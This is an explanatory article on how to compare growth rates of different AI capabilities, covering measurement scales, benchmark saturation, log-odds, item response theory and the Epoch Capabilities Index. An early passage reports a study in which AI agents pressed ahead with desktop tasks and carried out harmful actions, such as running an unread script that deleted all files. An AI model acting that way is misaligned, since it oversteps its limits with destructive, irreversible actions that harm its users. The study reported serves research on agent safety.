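# Comparing growth rates of different AI capabilities on a common scale

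## What it means for one AI capability to outpace another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are improving at many skills, including writing software, finding security flaws, solving mathematics problems and forecasting world events. Researchers test each skill separately and in different units. A coding test may measure the percentage of problems a system solves, while a forecasting test measures the average error of its predictions. People who follow AI progress still compare skills, saying, for example, that AI systems are improving faster at hacking than at forecasting. Such a comparison needs a common scale, or at least an argument for comparing the different units. Otherwise, whether it is true can depend on which units are used.

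One reason to ask whether one AI capability is outpacing another is the risk of accidents. An AI agent is a system that acts on a computer by itself, for example by running programs and editing files. If an agent's power to do damage grows faster than its foresight about the consequences of its actions, it might cause an unintended disaster. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 90 desktop tasks with a hidden problem. In one task, the agent had to run a script to tidy a folder that held two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name, without reading it, and so deleted all the files. Across nine models available in 2025, agents pressed on with such tasks 80.8% of the time on average. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, pressed on about as often as OpenAI's GPT-5, but because they were less able, they carried the harmful action through in only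 21.1% and 17.7% of tasks, against 45.5% for GPT-5. The study gives a reason to ask about growth but doesn't measure it, since it covers a single snapshot of nine models, and the researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sets out an opposing view, that catastrophe comes from competence in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

### How benchmark scores behave

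A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. On most benchmarks, the score is the share of tasks that a model completes. For example, a model that scores 50% on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, has solved half of the problems. Analysts plot the scores of successive models against time and fit a trend line. The slope of the line is the growth rate, in percentage points per year.

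Scores of this kind are less informative at both ends of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with five options, random guessing scores about 20%, which is called the guessing floor, so a score of 24% shows almost no knowledge. On a test without a guessing floor, a model with some skill can still score zero if every task is too hard. At the top end, a benchmark is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish them. Errors in the answer key can cause saturation at scores below 100%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain such errors.

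Benchmark scores can level off near the maximum even when the underlying skill is improving as fast as before. A model family that rises from 40% to 70% in one year can gain at most 30 points in the next, and will probably gain fewer. For this reason, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a numerical test for speed-ups in AI progress, accepts only a benchmark that has several years of scores and is still far from saturation.

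Even in the middle of the range, the size of a gain is hard to interpret. Lizka Vaintrob's essay *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives the example of a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, which means that a model has solved 60 more of the 300 problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so only examining the problems can show which happened.

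### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for this difficulty comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by the ways their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

An ordinal scale shows which of two things is greater, but not by how much. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If a geologist replaces the hardness values 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 11, the harder mineral still has the higher number, so no information is lost. The same is true of any monotone transformation, meaning any rescaling that keeps the order of all values, even if it changes the distances between them.

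On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences. The values can be multiplied by a constant and added to another, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but they can't be squared. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, is an interval scale with a true zero, and its values can only be multiplied by a constant, as when converting inches to centimetres. "Twice as much" has a meaning only on a ratio scale. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C doubles the number in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where it goes from 50 to 68.

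Stevens concluded from this that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same under all equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers. David Hand's review *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates this rule. A comparison of growth rates has to meet the same condition.

Doubling time is the growth statistic that appears most often in discussions of AI. It is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. If a quantity grows from x₀ to x₁ over a period t, then

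doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(x₁/x₀).

A quantity that goes from 1 to 8 in 18 months has doubled three times, so its doubling time is six months. The formula uses the ratio x₁/x₀, so it requires a ratio scale, which is one with a true zero. The length of task that AI systems can complete, measured in hours of human work, meets this requirement because it is a duration. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives its average doubling time since 2019 as about seven months, with a possible acceleration in 2024. A doubling time for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, would be meaningless because the index has no true zero.

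Percent correct belongs to two types of scale, depending on what it is taken to measure. As a count of tasks, it is a ratio scale, since 20% is twice as many solved tasks as 10%. As a measure of skill, it is at best ordinal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every current measure of AI capability is at best ordinal in this sense. On his account, inferring real ability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to the quantity the test measures, and then from that quantity to the ability. Claims about order need only a positive link at each step, so a person who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than a person who scores 4. Claiming that the first person is 50% better requires links that are almost laws of nature, and most skills have no such links.

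*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that a benchmark can be useful even if it misses parts of real-world performance, because it only has to capture how fast capabilities change, not their level. But under Stevens's classification, measuring a rate requires a scale with equal steps, while ranking levels requires only an ordinal scale. The argument works better for a narrower purpose. If companies and regulators agree in advance on one benchmark and one baseline trend, everyone can verify a departure from that trend, whatever change in skill it represents. This does not justify comparing the slope on a coding benchmark with the slope on a forecasting benchmark.

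### Four meanings of "outpaces"

The sentence "A outpaces B" can stand for four different claims, and they do not need the same kind of scale.

**A passes a named threshold before B does.** For example, AI systems might match professional programmers before they match the best human forecasters. This claim needs only an ordinal scale for each skill, plus the dates. A monotone transformation of the scores moves the threshold with them, so the crossing date does not change. The result still depends on the choice of thresholds, and choosing an easy one for A and a hard one for B decides it in advance. Even a single benchmark may not rank two models clearly. Vaintrob describes two Google models, one of which solved roughly 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest tier, while the other solved 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight each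 tier gets.

**A gains more than B, each in its own units.** Suppose a coding score rises by 30 points while the Brier score of a forecasting system (the mean squared error of its probability forecasts, where lower is better) falls by 0.02. The changes are in different units, so nobody can say which is larger. Growth rates remove the units, so a child's 5% gain in height can be compared with a 15% gain in weight, but both quantities must be measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Growth rates also depend on which quantity is measured. If the side of a square doubles every two years, its area doubles every year. In the same way, a skill can appear to grow twice as fast when an analyst measures it by one quantity rather than another.

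When people say that one AI capability is outpacing another, most seem to mean that the first is gaining more than the second in a shared unit. This comparison needs an interval scale that covers both skills. For such a scale to work, tasks from the two fields must have a common order of difficulty, and one unit must represent the same amount of progress in both fields and at every level.

**A gains more than B relative to people.** A system might go from an average programmer to a very good one, but only from a poor forecaster to an average one over the same period. To support this claim, researchers need to know how a specific group of people performs on the same tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. A system can also gain on people quickly and still be far behind them.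 *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says this is true of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, compared with the tasks professionals routinely sustain.

### An example with two tests

Over one year, the best model's score might rise from 50% to 80% on test A and from 90% to 97% on test B.

In percentage points, A is clearly faster, gaining 30 points (from 50% to 80%) while B gains 7 (from 90% to 97%). Many statisticians would use log-odds instead, on the grounds that points near the top are harder to gain. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They rise from 1 to 4 on test A, a factor of 4, and from 9 to about 32.3 on test B, a factor of about 3.6. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.39 and 1.28, so A is still faster, but only slightly.

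An engineer who cares about failures would compare error rates. The error rate falls from 50% to 20% on test A, a factor of 2.5, and from 10% to 3% on test B, a factor of 3.3, so B improves faster by this measure.

The three results are consistent because the growth in the odds equals the growth in right answers multiplied by the shrinkage in wrong ones. That gives 1.6 × 2.5 = 4 for test A and about 1.08 × 3.33 = 3.6 for test B. Log-odds combine both changes, so test A comes out ahead because its larger gain in right answers outweighs test B's larger reduction in wrong ones.

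The comparison in log-odds is also sensitive to errors in the answer key and to guessing. Suppose that 2% of the questions on test B have a wrong answer in the key, so that the models always lose those marks. The highest possible score is then 98%, and the odds of a right answer on the sound questions go from 90:8 to 97:1. Test B's gain in log-odds becomes 2.15, well above test A's 1.39. Correcting for guessing can instead favor test A. If test A has five options per question, the correction raises its gain from 1.39 to 1.61.

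| Way of measuring the gain | Test A (50% to 80%) | Test B (90% to 97%) | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 7 | A |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 1.28 | A |
| Shrinkage of error | 2.5 times | 3.3 times | B |
| Log-odds, if 2% of B's answer key is wrong | 1.39 | 2.15 | B |
| Log-odds, if A has a 20% guessing floor | 1.61 | 1.28 | A |

Points, log-odds and the (inverted) error rate are monotone transformations of each other, so they put scores in the same order, but they can give different answers about which capability grew faster. If a growth comparison reverses under a monotone transformation, the result depends on the choice of scale, and that choice needs to be justified before concluding that one capability outpaced another.

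The justification for choosing one unit over another usually has to come from outside the test. Lewis gives two cases that fit the example. For an autopilot, almost all the value lies in removing the last few failures, so the reduction in error is a sensible unit. For scientific breakthroughs, a system that succeeds one time in ten may already be transformative, and a higher success rate adds comparatively little. Knowing which case a test resembles gives a reason to prefer one row of the table over another.

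### When a comparison survives rescaling

Some comparisons hold under every monotone transformation of the scores. Suppose two groups of models take the same test, and over the same period one group rises from 50% to 80% while the other rises from 60% to 70%. The first group's range contains the second's, so its gain is larger under any monotone rescaling. If neither range contains the other, one such rescaling makes the first group faster and another makes the second group faster.

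If one capability's range of scores contains another's, the first has grown more only if both sets of scores share a single order. Scores on two separate tests do not. A score of 60% on a forecasting test does not lie between 50% and 80% on a coding test in any meaningful sense. An analyst can rescale each test independently, so one range containing the other proves nothing about which capability grew more.

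Economists who study schools have met the same problem with children's test scores, which provide far more data than there is for AI. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied the gap in reading scores between black and white children in the United States. In one of their two data sets, the published scale shows the gap growing from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread). Bond and Lang then searched for other scales that keep every child in the same order. They found some that show no growth in the gap and others that double it. They explain that there is no reason to count successive skills, such as reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, as equal steps, and that the size of the gap depends on how many steps each skill is assigned.

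Converting scores to percentiles does not solve the problem, as Bond and Lang also note. A percentile scale is another monotone transformation, and using it assumes that every step in rank has the same value.

*Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability* (Nielsen 2015, preliminary draft) measures how far a test's true scale would have to differ from its published scale to reverse a finding. Findings about which group was ahead at one date were robust. To reverse the reading gap between black and white students in one survey, the two scales would have to differ by at least 2 standard deviations somewhere in the range. Findings about whether a gap had grown were much less robust. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations was enough to reverse the change in the reading gap between students from richer and poorer families. Comparisons of AI growth rates are of this less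 robust type because they concern changes over time.

A finding that two capabilities grew equally also depends on the choice of scale. Economists often assume that two groups would have changed by the same amount if a policy had not affected one of them. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that this assumption holds on every order-preserving scale essentially only if the population splits into one part where the policy reached people as if at random and another whose outcomes do not change over time. Two AI skills that start at different levels and both improve are unlikely to meet such a condition.

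The size of a gain can still carry information. Nielsen gives the example of three students with scores of 1000, 1500 and 1510 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The student with 1500 is very probably closer in ability to the one with 1510 than to the one with 1000, even if the scale is uneven. How much a comparison of gains can be trusted depends on how strange a rescaling would have to be to reverse it. In the example of tests A and B, changing from log-odds to error rates reverses the result, and both scales are in everyday use.

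Bond and Lang list three ways to respond. The first is to accept only the conclusions that hold on every scale, though there are often few of these. The second is to assume a shape for the distribution of the underlying skill and choose the scale that fits it. The third is to tie the scores to an outcome that already has a meaningful unit, such as earnings. Researchers who compare AI capabilities have made similar choices, which have produced four kinds of common scale.

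Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a related method to join separate benchmarks. Time horizons express a model's ability as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Human percentiles place a model's result within the range of results that people achieve on the same tasks. Elicitation-adjusted scores correct for the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers used to draw out a model's best performance, so that better testing is not mistaken for a better model.

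## One ability scale for models and tests: item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had taken different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models. The index included 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Combining them lets analysts compare models released too far apart for any single benchmark to distinguish between them.

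### The formula

The index rests on one equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability, a latent (unobserved) ability that the method infers from scores. D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units as C. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply its score rises with ability. The link function σ is the assumed curve that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into an expected score between 0 and 1. Epoch uses the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50% on it.

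Suppose α = 1. A score of 27% puts a model 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) is about 0.27. A score of 88% puts another model 2 units above it, because σ(2) is about 0.88, so the two models are 3 units apart. If α = 2, the same scores put them half a unit below and 1 unit above, which is 1.5 units apart. The distance between two models therefore depends on the test's slope, α, as well as on their scores.

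In Epoch's data, WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of 14 points centred on that difficulty would raise a model from 36% to 64% on WeirdML and from 19% to 81% on ARC-AGI. In percentage points, the skill that ARC-AGI tests seems to grow more than twice as fast. Under the formula, ability has grown by 14 points in both cases, and the difference comes from the tests' different slopes.

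Rearranging the formula shows that the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals α(C − D), so ability is the log-odds, shifted and stretched by a different amount for each test. Lewis points out that METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, uses nearly the same equation for its time horizons, with the logarithm of human working time in place of D.

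### How overlapping scores link the tests

Two models can share a scale without taking the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. Suppose models P and Q score 27% and 50% on test 1, and Q and a stronger model, R, score 27% and 88% on test 2. With α = 1 on both tests, Q is 1 unit above P, and R is 3 units above Q, so R is 4 units above P. Q's ability equals test 1's difficulty and is 1 unit below test 2's, so test 2 is 1 unit harder. The formula then predicts the unmeasured scores, about 95% for R on test 1 and about 12% for P on test 2.

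The example takes the slopes as given. To estimate them from data, the tests need at least two models in common. Suppose two models score 27% and 88% on one test, and 27% and 62% on another. The gap between them in log-odds is 3 on the first test and 1.5 on the second. Their difference in ability is the same on both tests, so the first test must have twice the slope. Two shared models give the tests a common zero and a common unit, just as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit.

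With many models and benchmarks, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. It excluded models with three or fewer benchmark results. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative about ability.

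IRT normally works on single questions that each test-taker passes or fails. Epoch instead uses the average score on a whole benchmark, because developers often do not publish results for each question. One drawback, described in the Rosetta Stone paper, is that a benchmark split into two halves counts twice in the fit, even though the questions are the same.

In autumn 2026, Epoch switched from a fitting method that found the single set of values with the smallest squared error to a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the benefits. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that published scores moved by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's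 model of early 2023.

The Bayesian version's noise formula can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch clips them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argued in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results. This is plausible, because lowering the upper cut-off from 99.9% to 99% reduces the log-odds from 6.9 to 4.6. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that amounts to 11 index points if a model's ability is estimated from that score alone. The effect on a published value should be smaller because every model has several scores, but Epoch also assumes that noise shrinks towards both ends of the range, so a score near 100% counts as precise evidence.

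### Zero and unit

The scores do not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every ability C and every difficulty D leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Halving all abilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes α leaves α(C − D) unchanged, so the predictions stay the same here too. More data cannot settle either choice. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem and usually fix the zero and the unit by convention.

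The Rosetta Stone paper did so by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 had an ability of 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. Epoch's current method first makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1, then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The method sets the values of these two models, the anchors, by convention, so they have no uncertainty of their own. The interval around any other model describes its position relative to the anchors.

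Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and says it may revisit the anchors as new models are released. It also says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. If so, the index is an interval scale, and ratios of scores are not meaningful. GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.

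Linear growth on this scale need not be linear in other quantities. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

### The current growth rate

A single index gives a single growth rate at any time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier, meaning the best model available at each date, has improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

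The older scale gives a similar figure. The Rosetta Stone paper found that the frontier advanced 0.55 units a year. Its scale shows a gap of 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which corresponds to 20 index points, so the frontier rate converts to about 13 points a year.

The newest record is well above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scores 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and growth of 14 points a year from there would have put the frontier at about 168 in November. The extra 6 points equal about five months of progress at that rate. The gap is about as wide as the 90% interval around Fable 5's score, and Bogaart and colleagues stress that the new model is just one data point.

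The rate also depends on which models an analyst counts. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* divides the frontier by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, the industry's two apparent speedups were one speedup at each company, with the lead passing between them.

METR has examined Anthropic's progress more closely, with access to unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, gives the central estimate of the rate of progress as twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence includes scores on the capabilities index. METR's chart of these scores has a recent trend of 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different selections of models.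 A one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the data quite well. The estimated acceleration therefore depends on whether the analyst treats the Mythos models as a one-time jump or as part of a continuous trend.

### Why two indices have unrelated units

The choice of zero and unit does little harm within one index, because it affects all models alike. It matters when an analyst fits two separate indices, say one on coding tests and one on forecasting tests. The analyst can replace every coding ability C by aC + b, for any positive a, without changing any predicted score, and can rescale the forecasting index in the same way with different constants, a′ and b′. This multiplies the yearly gain in coding by a and the yearly gain in forecasting by a′, so the ratio of the two gains changes by the factor a/a′, which can be any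 positive number. Whether coding grows twice as fast as forecasting therefore depends on the units the analyst picked.

Pinning both indices at the same two models looks like a remedy. The following invented numbers show what it does.

| Model | Coding, before pinning | Forecasting, before pinning | Coding, pinned | Forecasting, pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (first anchor) | 1 | 1 | 130 | 130 |
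| Y (second anchor) | 4 | 1.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Z (later model) | 7 | 1.75 | 170 | 160 |

Both pinned indices rise by 20 points between X and Y because of the pinning, whatever the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out 413 days apart, so every index pinned at these two models grows by 17.7 points a year between them, however much the skill improved.

After the second anchor, the pinned indices do show whether each skill's growth sped up or slowed down. In the table, coding gains another 20 points from Y to Z, as much as between the anchors, while forecasting gains 10, half as much. The ratio of a later gain to an earlier gain on the same index does not depend on its zero or its unit. If Z came as long after Y as Y came after X, an analyst can therefore say that coding kept its pace and forecasting slowed down, but not which skill grew more in total. This is the sense in which Epoch calls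 changes in slope informative and absolute slopes meaningless.

Pinning can also magnify noise. An error of 0.1 on the unpinned scale becomes 0.7 points in the coding index and 4 points in the forecasting index, because the forecasting anchors are closer together. Later trends are therefore less reliable for skills that improved less between the anchors.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To build each one, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in that field. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices all rise at the overall pace of the general index, so analysts cannot use them to compare long-term trends between fields.

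A simplified case shows why this removes differences in growth. Suppose that newer models' log-odds rise by 3 a year on mathematics tests and by 1 a year on coding tests. The general fit gives each model only one ability. If that ability rises by 1 unit a year, the best fit gives the mathematics tests a slope of 3 and the coding tests a slope of 1. An analyst who then estimates ability from mathematics alone divides the yearly gain of 3 by the slope of 3 and gets growth of 1 unit a year. Coding alone also gives 1 unit a year, so the faster growth in mathematics shows up only in its higher slope.

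A steep slope may mean that models improve quickly in a field, but it also occurs when the questions on a test are all about equally hard, and benchmark averages do not separate the two causes. The general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch adds 34 and refits everything before it estimates the cybersecurity index, but that index has the same limit.

The separate indices are still useful for comparing models at one date. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index at the time, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Epoch notes that the indices can also reveal sudden jumps, or a family of models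 that goes from weak to strong in one field.

### Four abilities in one fit

If separate fits have unrelated units, one option is to estimate several abilities in a single fit. In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch did this by extending the index to give every test-taker four abilities instead of one.

A single ability score describes AI models fairly well, because models rank similarly on different benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, though a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. A single score can't describe both models and people, because most people do nearly perfectly on visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse.

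In the extension, the expected score depends on a weighted sum of the four abilities:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, and a₁ to a₄ are positive weights for how much the benchmark depends on each. The difficulty is d, and the guessing floor is g, which is 0.25 on a test with four options. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

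The test-takers include nine groups of people, called tiers, ranging from average people to committees of domain experts. Two of the tiers consist of high-school students. On the hardest version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant field scored 81%, while highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below chance.

Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and weights explain these scores equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes.

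The researchers therefore added two assumptions about order. The strict one is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still disagreed about the axes. The softer one is that each release in a model family improves on the last, and by more after a longer gap, unless the scores show otherwise. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes. The fit also predicted left-out scores far better than a fit with a single ability did.

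The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that draw on them most purely.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models, September 2026 | Projected crossings in six of the ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual puzzles) | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP chemistry and biology | Above every tier, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95 | Already past |
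| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ (older question sets) | Below people, but the best current models have not taken these tests | No projection |

The other four runs produce the same axes but place the human tiers differently, on average 2.7 units lower on the Agentic Capabilities axis and 0.7 units higher on the Fluid Intelligence axis. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. Under the four-run solution, AI models will soon pass every human tier on long tasks but are still below the average person on visual puzzles. Even in the majority solution, the 95% intervals for some crossings extend to 2035. The science result also deserves caution, because every model since 2023 sits above the human tiers on that axis, which the researchers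 take as a sign that the tests reward breadth of recall.

The four slopes come from one fit but do not share a unit. If an analyst doubles every ability on the Agentic Capabilities axis and halves every weight on it, each predicted score stays the same. The same holds for the other three axes, so a convention has to set the unit of each axis, and that choice affects how the slopes compare. A steeper line on one axis therefore does not show that ability grew faster there than on another.

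The crossing dates depend less on the choice of scale, because rescaling an axis moves the AI models and the human tiers together. But projected dates also assume that progress continues in a straight line, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

The assumption that newer releases are better also affects the slopes directly, because it builds some growth into the estimates, especially where scores are scarce. The researchers made no projection for the Legacy QA axis because recent models' positions there come from this assumption, not from test results. Epoch's own index makes no assumption about release dates. None of the benchmarks that gave the axes their names test forecasting, so the extension provides no estimate of growth in that skill.

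### How the link function sets the distances

Even within one index, whether two gains are equal depends on the curve that converts ability into scores. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 27%, 50% and 73% on the same test. Under the logistic curve, the two yearly gains in ability are equal. Statisticians also use S-shaped curves that approach one end of the range faster than the other, and the table shows the results for the same scores under two of them.

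| Link function | Expected score, with x = α(C − D) | Gain from 27% to 50% | Gain from 50% to 73% | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 0.99 | 0.99 | Steady |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − e^(−e^x) | 0.79 | 0.64 | Slowing down |
| Log-log | e^(−e^(−x)) | 0.64 | 0.79 | Speeding up |

Lewis makes this objection to the index in general terms, arguing that the link function determines the distances between models and that other functions can fit benchmark data as well as the logistic one. Epoch uses the same curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and slope. On every test in the index, a rise from 22% to 37% therefore represents about the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%, which Lewis finds doubtful.

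Lewis considers the effect of this choice fairly minor for the overall picture, though the distance between two neighbouring models can change noticeably. Scores on the index have a correlation of 0.97 with the plain ranking of the models, so the broad pattern stays the same even if one discards the distances. S-shaped curves differ most near 0% and 100%, so an index depends less on the choice of curve if it estimates each model's ability mainly from mid-range scores. Epoch's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% helps here. The choice matters more for measuring acceleration, which requires comparing the sizes of gains.

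An analyst can get a firmer unit by giving all tests the same slope. In the resulting Rasch model, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. Chess ratings work similarly, since a given rating lead means the same odds of winning against any opponent. But benchmarks differ in slope, so somebody would have to select tests that fit the model. Lewis adds that such a unit would still measure success at answering questions, not the underlying skill. An analyst can instead let each test have its own curve, which produces a Mokken scale. This scale shows the order of the models but not how far apart they are.

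Comparing coding and forecasting with the Rasch model treats one unit of each as equal simply because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Section 1 compared log-odds on tests A and B in this way, and errors in an answer key were enough to reverse the result.

### Newer tests and the acceleration of 2024

The tests in the index have changed over time, which may explain part of the acceleration it is best known for. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the ability of frontier models rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The paper's method for detecting such accelerations also reported one in 38% of cases on average in simulated data that had none, and the researchers recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

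Lewis proposes that the tests produced the break. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. These tests discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about 2 times when Lewis drops the term that shrinks all the slopes in the fit.

A change in the tests' subject matter can create a break in the trend even when the pace of progress is constant. Suppose that general knowledge improves by a constant 6 units a year and mathematical reasoning by a constant 14. If most of the older tests measure knowledge and most of the newer ones measure reasoning, a single ability score follows knowledge first and reasoning later. Its slope rises from 6 to 14, although neither skill is improving faster. The formula can correct for a steeper test through α, but not for a change in what the tests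 measure.

Lewis reports that Epoch replied by checking whether the acceleration appeared in other measures. It appeared in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML alone.

Lewis reads the same three results as support for the rival explanation. The mathematics group's only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than those of the later ones. METR's measure also combines an easier set of tasks with a harder set that probably discriminates more sharply, so it could have the same flaw. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a low slope, and it shows no break. Lewis calls the argument far from conclusive.

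WeirdML deserves some weight in this dispute. Because its slope is shallow, one unchanged set of tasks can cover a long stretch of progress, so a general acceleration should show up there. But it is one test in one field, and reasoning may help less with its tasks than with others. A better check would be to run the older benchmarks on current models, as proposed in the four-axis extension, and the newer benchmarks on older models. Then a change of tests could no longer cause a break in the trend.

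The most recent part of any trend is the least certain. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The Rosetta Stone paper says the fit therefore probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. A model that does well on one of them may then get an ability estimate that is too high until more results arrive.

### Growth scales in school testing

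Schools have tried to measure growth on a single scale for much longer. To follow children over several years, testers link exams for different ages into one scale, a practice called vertical scaling. It has the same problem as the index. Lewis notes that the linking method can shrink or expand the scale, so that children's progress seems to stall or speed up as they go through school, and that there is little evidence of which result is right.

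Gaps between groups also depend on the scale, as with the reading scores that Bond and Lang studied. A school question bank may contain hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. By comparison, Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the index, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

Some comparisons avoid the problem by using only the order of the scores. For example, an analyst can estimate the probability that a randomly chosen child from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen child from another. This probability stays the same if the scores are transformed in a way that preserves their order, so the analyst can track it from year to year and compare it between two tests with different units.

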